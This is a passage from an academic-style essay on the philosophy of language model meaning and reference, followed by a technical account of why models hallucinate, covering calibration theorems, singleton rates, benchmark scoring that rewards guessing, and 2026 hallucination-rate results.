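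Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, remove the obstacle by changing the theory. They argue that philosophers' accounts of reference include human peculiarities that an account for AI should leave out. In their account, a system can denote the dominant causal source of information it received in training. A model's use of "Peano" therefore refers to Peano if the information stored under that name came mainly from him, through however many writers, even if most of it is false. But the principle arguably gives the wrong result for Luke, since his single piece of information came from Gödel's proof with the wrong name attached.

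Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a different problem for this principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source of a model's information under that name is a famous boxer, the principle implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. This counts against any principle that considers only training. The objection is weaker if the principle also considers the conversation, because the customer's own details are then the source of what the model outputs about him.

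Other philosophers accept that models lack intentions but deny that this matters. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys several such replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition. Koch's reply handles the aardvark case fairly well. The intention matters there because it separates continuing an old use from starting a new one, and a model can track that difference through context. After a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, a model will normally keep using the name for the aardvark, and after a question about Waterloo it will use the name for the emperor.

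Inheritance cannot explain new names, however. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as part of a picture composed of keyboard characters. Such a name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. They suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions if these give the most workable explanation of what it does. That may be right, but it relies on the mental states that inheritance was supposed to make unnecessary.

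### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further than doubting reference. They argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning of any kind, from two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those attitudes.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her words have a true reading and all her listeners chose it, and they conclude that her intention helps determine what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters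 could belong to many possible languages and a speaker has to connect her words to one set of conventions. Even "boot" differs between Canada, where it means footwear, and Britain, where it can also mean part of a car. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

The bat case is persuasive, but it supports less than the premise claims. In it, an intention determines which of two existing English meanings the sentence has. Without the intention, the sentence might be ambiguous rather than meaningless. The general argument still has to show that only an intention can make a string English. Training on English text or a prompt in English might do so instead.

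Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Software splits text into tokens, which often do not match meaningful units, and gives each token a vector that is the same whatever the word means, so "bat" gets the same vector for the animal and the equipment. Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs that result would be about tokens rather than bats.

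Part of this is mistaken, because a transformer's later layers give "bat" different vectors in passages about caves and about cricket, as they do with "bank". The inference from the training objective is also weak. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from the fact that training minimises prediction error that a model does nothing but predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise can be tested by experiment under their own definitions, which say that an implicit belief consists of internal units that correlate with parts of the thing it is about, and an implicit intention is a link from such units to behaviour. The beaker experiment found something of both kinds, but only for beakers in a text. This falls well short of showing that a model has a concept of real bats, though it does show that training on text can produce more than beliefs about which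 token follows which.

If a model's outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote them, which gives the outputs what they call "ersatz" meaning. Lederman and Mahowald instead compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful pages because the originals were meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning only because the machine leaves her text intact, and that a model does not preserve text in this way.

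They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would be identical to one trained on ours, so they argue that meaning has no influence on what a model learns. An externalist can accept that the two models would be identical. People on Earth and Twin Earth also have matching beliefs, but their word "water" refers to different liquids because it has a different history on each planet.

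### Two internalist views with opposite conclusions

Internalists look for meaning inside the mind or system that uses the words, and some of them think that models have it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning lies largely in the relations among concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet people understand it through its relations to concepts such as energy and friction. Human writers constantly use these relations, so a model could learn them from text without ever observing the world. The view closely resembles Brandom's inferentialism, and the successes with "not" and "every" in the 2026 tests support it for logical words.

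The main objection is that relations alone do not fix reference. "Water" has the same relations to other words on Earth and Twin Earth, but it refers to H₂O on Earth and to a different liquid, XYZ, on Twin Earth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the objection to logical words, where the view seems strongest. A sentence formed with "and" has the value 1 when both parts do, and 0 otherwise. An electrical circuit can follow that rule, with 1 for high voltage and 0 for low, without expressing "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same table describes "or". A defender can reply that a model's "and" has relations to thousands of other words, which leave far less room for reinterpretation than one table does. This reply helps more with "and" than with "water", because no number of relations between words would distinguish H₂O from XYZ.

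Millière and Buckner list other difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, changing one threatens to change them all. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, also included relations to perception and action, which a model trained only on text lacks. The most defensible position may be that relations account for most of what "and" or "perpetual motion machine" means, while history determines what "Peano" and "water" refer to.

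In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) argue as internalists for the opposite conclusion. They first limit the externalist argument to names and words for natural kinds. No chain of use, they argue, leads back from "democracy" or "love" to a particular thing in the world, and "here", "now" and "us" need a speaker in some place, at some time and with some companions. They at first call Mandelkern and Linzen's claim valid within those limits, but later reject it entirely because they hold that only people refer, not words. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference lies in what the reader's mind does with it. They conclude that neither models nor their words can refer, because models lack the mental systems that connect language to the world.

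The limits on scope are fair, though names and kinds of thing account for much of what people would want to check in a model's answer. The other objections are less convincing. Baggio and Murphy object that tokens have no natural history, since GPT-4's software splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But Luke's phone also turns his message into numbers that do not match words, and nobody thinks this stops "Peano" from referring. They also ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would be of any philosophical interest, however fluent, and they treat the answer as obvious, presumably no. Externalists would agree, because nobody has ever used the trails to refer. The example therefore supports Baggio and Murphy's position no more than it supports the externalist claim that history matters.

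### Grindrod on taking part in a practice

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that most of this debate starts from the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which both thoughts and sentences have. Many writers ask whether a model's internal states are about the world, and assume that if they are not, its sentences cannot be either. Grindrod rejects that assumption because a sentence belongs to a language that existed before the user did, so it can be about something while depending much less on the user's mind.

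Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state refers to something in the world when training has selected it for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. In their view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. According to Grindrod, they doubted that prediction alone could establish reference but thought that human feedback on whether answers are true might. He finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, since base models already produce text that seems meaningful.

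Grindrod turns instead to two theories of language. One comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought that a community maintains a body of information about each thing it names. Producers know the thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On this account, a model is a consumer of every name it uses. The sceptics would be right on the important point that the practice of using a name would not exist without producers, but consumers still use names in the full sense.

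The other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning by what words are for. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a new copy has the word's meaning if that usefulness helps explain why the copy exists. The ants' letters fail this condition because they are a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a language model meets it, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. A program that picks the most likely word after the previous one is sensitive to very few of these factors. The difference between the two looks like one of degree, and Grindrod does not specify how much sensitivity is enough.

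Evans required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice and not another, but Grindrod drops this condition. The hardest cases for him are words whose reference depends on the occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They argue that if a model outputs this, no fact determines what it has said, so it has said nothing. Grindrod suggests that the conversation that follows can sometimes settle a word's reference, and he accepts that the word "that" needs more work, because models cannot point or share a view of the room. But the output still has some content even if its pronouns are unsettled. On every reading in this example, one of the two women was wearing red glasses, so the output is false if neither was.

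### What it takes for an output to be false

A string of words is false only if it has truth conditions that the world does not meet. The ants' trail has no truth conditions, so it is not false. Baggio and Murphy apply this point to models. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano that includes the claim that he taught in Bologna. If its word "Peano" refers to nobody, that claim cannot be false, nor can the rest of the biography be true. Anyone who complains that models state falsehoods therefore grants that their outputs have at least borrowed meaning, in the sense of truth conditions that come from how people use the words. Baggio and Murphy deny that models refer, but they try to preserve this borrowed meaning by holding that an output is about whatever the same words would be about if a person had produced them.

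Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by describing hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", which places the truth conditions in the reader's interpretation and not in the output. Their position is consistent, but it makes little practical difference to a sentence like "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which every competent reader interprets in the same way. It matters more for ambiguous outputs, because they recommend interpreting a model in the way that yields the most knowledge. If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" and a cricket bat is stuck there, the useful reading is true and nothing makes the output false, whereas Sita's identical sentence was false because of what she intended.

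Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also bring in truth conditions at the point where a user interprets the output. For a user in situation h, let P_AI(h) be the propositions that the user takes from the output, and P_human(h) the propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable human sources. The output is free of hallucination when

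P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

so that everything in it is something such a person could have concluded. This definition separates hallucination from falsehood. If the reliable sources all contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it states a falsehood without hallucinating. If a model invents a date that happens to be correct, it hallucinates something true. The usual definition of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood reverses both verdicts. But both definitions require an output to have truth conditions, at least once a reader has interpreted it.

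The absence of intentions cannot explain why models produce falsehoods. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is as meaningless as its "Sydney is the capital of Australia", so meaninglessness does not explain why it outputs one rather than the other. Successful reference does not prevent falsehoods either. Luke's message was false about Peano because the name did refer to him, and a model that learns the name from the same article can repeat the mistake.

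## Why prediction and grading produce plausible falsehoods, 2021 to 2026

A model may credit Peano with Gödel's proof because an article in its training text did so. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for such copied falsehoods with 817 questions on health, law, politics and other subjects, each of which some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks.

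The training objective explains this pattern well, because a model that predicts text better also reproduces popular myths more faithfully. The scores are out of date, since they come from GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries. The questions also targeted misconceptions, so the 42% error rate does not apply to ordinary questions. Developers have since reduced errors of this kind through post-training.

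Copying errors from the training text does not explain every falsehood, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, and the training text is unlikely to have contained all three wrong dates.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

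To isolate this second cause, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) assumes training text with no false statements. A typical sentence might report that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard trained on such sentences correctly suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the same program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences, it makes up diners, dishes and restaurants, and nearly all of those sentences are false.

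Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when no rule lets a learner infer it from the facts in its training text. For example, a learner cannot work out what Alexa ate for lunch from descriptions of other lunches, however many it has seen. But it can learn the rule behind 572 < 120523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

Their theorem concerns models that are calibrated to the source of the training text rather than to correct answers. Statements that such a model generates with a given probability should, on average, occur that often in natural text. The theorem shows that such a model hallucinates arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. For example, if half of all posts about lunch report a lunch mentioned nowhere else, the model should make up about half of the lunches it reports.

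### Turning a predictor into a judge of validity

The 2025 paper derives this result from a more general one, which compares generating statements with judging them. It divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and it assumes that the training text comes from a distribution p that contains only valid statements. The base model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to statements in E.

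The judging task mixes two sources equally. Half of the statements come from p, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each with the same chance. A classifier has to decide which statements are valid. Any base model can serve as this classifier if someone adds one rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The classifier's share of wrong decisions is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem states that

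err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The second term, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For birthdays it is 1/364, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years). The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the text.

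The proof needs only a few steps. The classifier can reject a statement from the text or accept an error. Each source supplies half of the mixture, so

2 · err_iiv = (share of the text rejected) + (share of the errors accepted).

The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the classifier accepts a tenth of the errors, their combined probability is at least a tenth. So the share of errors that the classifier accepts is no larger than the probability that the model generates an accepted error.

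The first share differs by δ from the total probability that the model assigns to the statements it rejects. Each rejected valid statement has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total. The rest is the probability that the model generates a rejected error. The first share is therefore at most that probability plus |V|/|E| and δ. Adding the two results gives the theorem, 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

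Suppose that writers mention the birthdays of a hundred people equally often and always correctly. The training sample gives the birthdays of eighty of them and only the names of the other twenty. The model assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of the eighty true statements in the sample and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other twenty people, so each of those gets 1/36,500. There are 36,400 possible false statements about the hundred people, so the classifier's threshold is 1/36,400. All 7,300 statements fall just below it, and the classifier rejects them, including the twenty that are true.

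Those twenty make up 20% of what writers say, and so 10% of the mixture. The classifier makes no other mistakes, so err_iiv is 0.10. The model and the text both give 80% of their probability to the accepted statements, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 guesses about the twenty is right by chance.

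### Why prediction discourages caution

The model could make fewer errors by generating statements about the twenty less often. If it gave them 1% of its probability in total and shared the other 99% among the eighty, its error rate would fall to about 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, because δ would rise to 0.19. But the model would predict the text worse, because writers still mention the twenty a fifth of the time and the penalty for each such statement would be much higher. By the formula for the loss, the average penalty across all statements would rise by 0.43.

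Kalai and colleagues use the same effect to argue that δ should be small after training. They multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the model's total probability for the accepted statements minus the text's total, and δ is the size of that slope. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment or one close to it. Whether real models are calibrated has to be measured (the evidence comes later), but the calibration assumed here is weak, since it concerns only the totals on either side of one threshold.

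A language model can avoid hallucinating. One that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites its error-free training documents, though both predict new text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. Their lower bound on the error rate applies to models that fit the distribution of text well, as base models do.

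The argument also does not depend on prediction working one token at a time. A system that learned to assign probabilities to whole documents would have the same objective and face the same bound. Some researchers have blamed hallucination on token-by-token generation, since a model may begin a sentence that it has no true way to finish. Generating text this way may still cause extra errors in networks with limited computation.

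### Facts that appear only once

In practice nobody knows how many facts a corpus is missing. Kalai and Vempala used an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If one document is removed at random from the training data, the fact it reports will be missing from the rest exactly when that fact occurred only once. The share of documents whose facts occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document will report a new fact.

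Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The percentage is a share of statements in the training data, not of people. If Einstein's birthday appears 80 times and twenty other people's appear once each, 20 of the 21 people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 out of 100. The model's error rate is also weighted by how often each person comes up, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the rate suggests.

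The facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many other facts the training data lacks. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may memorise them perfectly, as the model in the example memorised eighty birthdays.

The guaranteed minimum error rate is the singleton rate minus three terms, and it holds with a probability of 99%. The first term, for birthdays, is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because "I don't know" now counts as a second valid answer. The second is δ, and the third covers sampling error and equals (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the minimum is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million, while ten thousand examples are too few to guarantee any minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton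 rate, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

The bound does not apply to the capital of Australia, because thousands of documents state it. Nor does it apply to spelling or arithmetic, which follow patterns that a learner can apply to new cases. This removes one reason for errors, but a base model can still answer "Sydney" if enough of its training text contains that mistake.

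Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to references, which models had become notorious for inventing. (One court fined lawyers $5,000 over research that contained invented cases.) Nearly every published article is listed in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes. Few references therefore appear only once in the training data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent them. A likelier cause is that the network had too little capacity to store every title alongside everything else it learned.

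### Where a gap in meaning could still matter

The proof works for any set E of statements that never occur in the training text, even if none of them is false. The paper's examples include misspelled greetings. The proof relies on counting statements and adding probabilities, so it holds whether or not the model understands what the statements mean.

This weakens the claim that models hallucinate because they lack meaning. Suppose a system captures the truth conditions of every sentence about Ann's birthday, including the fact that exactly one of the 365 dates is right. If its training text never mentions the date, those truth conditions don't help it choose one. Its best prediction of what people write about Ann would still spread probability over all the dates, and sampling from those probabilities would produce a falsehood 364 times out of 365. Unlike the incoherent answers about Fido,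 each falsehood would be consistent with the system's other output about her.

A system can also avoid hallucination without plausibly understanding what it says. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

A failure to capture meaning can still produce errors, because the theorem covers misclassification from any cause. Kalai and colleagues list poor models as one such cause, alongside missing facts. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after both. If the two beginnings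 are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word out and counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so their answers differed because of how well each could use it.

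These cases suggest a way to tell the two causes apart. If the right answer follows from what the model has read, by a rule of language or a chain of inference, then a better grasp of meaning should help. For example, a model that has read that Mary has two cats should not deny that she has a cat. If the answer does not follow from anything the model has read, it needs more information to answer and should otherwise abstain. Invented birthdays and dissertation titles are mostly errors of this second kind, so they are poor evidence that a model lacks semantics.

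### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach an assistant to abstain when it lacks the facts, since the assistant no longer has to match the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not fully happened, because developers judge models mostly by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

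Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. Under accuracy scoring, guessing gains 0.6 points on average, while abstaining gains zero. If each error loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model does better by abstaining.

Penalizing wrong answers can change model rankings substantially. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 right. Accuracy scoring puts the guesser ahead by 640 to 600, despite its 360 wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the abstainer still scores 600 and the guesser scores −440.

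Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucination. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would do little to reduce hallucination while the tests that decide a model's reputation reward guessing.

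Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model with confidence c, the expected score of an answer is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) A threshold of zero gives no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy scoring.

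Earlier tests had also penalised errors, as some school examinations do, but most did not state the penalty in the prompt. A model therefore had to guess how cautious to be, and no single policy is best for every penalty. If the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, a model can do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with it, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

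*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, a later version of the same group's work, describes a test of such instructions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes accompanying the code, the experiment gave four leading models all 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. It varied the instructions about when to abstain and graded the answers with SimpleQA's own grading prompt. Because this design changes the instructions but not the training, it can show whether models guess less when told that errors are penalized, but not whether right-or-wrong benchmarks taught them to guess.

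That causal claim is the weaker half of the 2025 paper. The arithmetic about expected scores is correct, but it applies to a model that maximises its benchmark score. Developers also train models on human preferences and on their own rewards, which they rarely publish, and some of these may already penalise falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons. Grading therefore had not prevented progress, although the company describes hallucination as a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

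### Objections and refinements

The bound is informative only where wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The result about singletons also assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others. Real facts often come with clues: a surname may suggest where someone was born, and a scholar's later work is related to the title of their dissertation. A good model can use these clues to guess better than chance, though it will seldom recover an exact title.

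Other assumptions probably make the theorem understate how often models err. Real training text contains errors, and users ask questions unlike any in it, including some with false presuppositions, which have no correct direct answer. Some questions have a definite answer that is impractical to compute, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, and a model that answers them will nearly always be wrong.

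Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, every model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are true. Das and Srivastava proved that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

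The proof assumes that true statements are rare, with at most K in total, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. If there are |U| unseen statements, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. Any given unseen statement is therefore almost certainly false, so a model that gives some probability to even one of them almost certainly hallucinates at least occasionally.

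They also bound the rate of falsehoods among unseen statements. If at most one in every thousand unseen statements is true, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model assigns to unseen statements goes to falsehoods. More training data does not change that proportion, although it may reduce the total probability the model assigns to unseen statements. For example, the cautious model with the hundred birthdays gave up calibration and cut its errors from about 20% to 1%, but only by cutting its statements about the twenty unknown people to 1%.

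This result is more general than the earlier ones, but its second assumption is very strong. As Das and Srivastava point out, the framework has no semantic notion of truth. A fact is a statement that the source of the training text might produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a sentence that is not in Wikipedia. A correct sum that nobody has written down and a new paraphrase of a familiar fact would both count as hallucinations. A model that can infer new truths from old ones violates the assumption, because its inferences justify treating some unseen statements as likelier than others. Many of those inferences depend on knowledge of meaning and logic. The theorem therefore describes what happens where that knowledge no longer helps, and it doesn't establish how far that knowledge extends.

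Das and Srivastava's experiment is only loosely related to factual error. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether new sentences could be reviews. The share judged not to be plausible reviews closely followed the share of sentences that were new. But a sentence can pass as a review and be false, or fail because it is nonsense that states nothing. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new outputs.

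Retrieval changes the information available to a system by letting it look up documents before it answers. Kalai and Vempala support consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training data. This would help with references, which were probably in the training data but which the network did not store. It would not supply a birthday that the training data never contained, though a live search might. Once a system has retrieved the relevant document, there is no statistical reason for it to contradict that document, because it can check each claim against the text.

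Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers systems that search. Their theorem does hold for any distribution over answers, however a system produces them. Searching lowers the error rate by making valid answers easier to recognise. When a search finds nothing, valid answers are no easier to recognise than before, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

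### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that distinguishes not knowing an answer from guessing. Its questions cover business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. The hallucination rate on this test is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

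The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the stated rule with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, so a model that maximised the score would answer whenever it was more than 50% confident. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

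Results from September 2026 show how accuracy can hide guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers increased from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, which cancelled the accuracy gain in the net score, whereas a test that counted only right answers would have shown the newer model as better.

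A model can also improve on both measures at once. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so the gain in accuracy could not have caused such a large fall. Astra must have declined to answer, or answered only in part, far more often when it did not have the right answer.

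In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later results are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the most accurate model on the list still guessed often. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the scores, because 86 models did almost equally well on the public questions and the company's private ones.

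Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it cannot store nearly as many facts as the leading models, but it can keep its rate low by declining to answer when it lacks the relevant facts.

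## Why the falsehoods sound certain, 2022 to 2026

A model that guesses a birthday could mark the date as a guess with "I think" or "possibly". Usually it gives only the date. Missing facts and grading that rewards guesses explain why the model gives a wrong date, but they don't fully explain why the sentence expresses no doubt. The model's internal probabilities often do reflect that doubt.

### Strings, answers and wording

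Suppose people ask a model many times for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and its replies have these (invented) probabilities.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Luganville." | 0.16 |
| "It's Luganville." | 0.14 |
| "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." | 0.10 |
| "Port Vila." | 0.20 |
| "It's Port Vila." | 0.15 |
| Flat statements naming various other towns | 0.25 |

"Confidence" can mean the probability of a single string of tokens, and by that measure the model's most probable reply is "Port Vila." It can also mean the total probability of all the wordings of one answer, which is higher for Luganville (0.40) than for Port Vila (0.35). Or it can mean the certainty that the words express. Every reply in the table is a flat assertion, so anyone who read just one would think the model was sure.

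The model may still be perfectly calibrated about its answers. Suppose its most probable answer to each of a thousand questions has a total probability of 0.40, and 400 of these answers are right. That is perfect calibration, yet the other 600 answers are false and stated without hedging. A user can detect the model's uncertainty only by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, and most users ask once.

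### Calibration in base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled each possible answer with a letter, and the model predicted a letter. Each answer therefore had only one wording, so the probability of the string was also the probability of the answer. In this format, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often they were right, even on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. The models were evidently better at comparing specific answers than at judging whether any of them was right.

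The researchers also had models propose an answer and then give a probability that it was true. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but mostly stayed near 50% without them. Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are ones it also rates as likely to be true.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less well afterward. Post-training also greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful while making its probabilities a poorer guide to which answers are true.

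### Why calibration extends to answers

Open questions are harder because the model must spread its probability over many wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, often with the help of another language model. They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, they tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they replied with a phrase or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

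The training objective scores tokens rather than whole answers, so it needs explaining why a model would be calibrated about its answers. Suppose a model's most probable answer has a total probability of 0.7 on some set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down every wording of that answer until the total was 0.6, and scaling up everything else to match, would lower the part of the average loss that depends on this choice from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about its most probable answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues had used similar reasoning for a single threshold, while the newer theorem covers every level of confidence.

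A network that writes one token at a time can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before the first token, which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment if the network has such estimates throughout the reply. They also assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which has only partial theoretical support.

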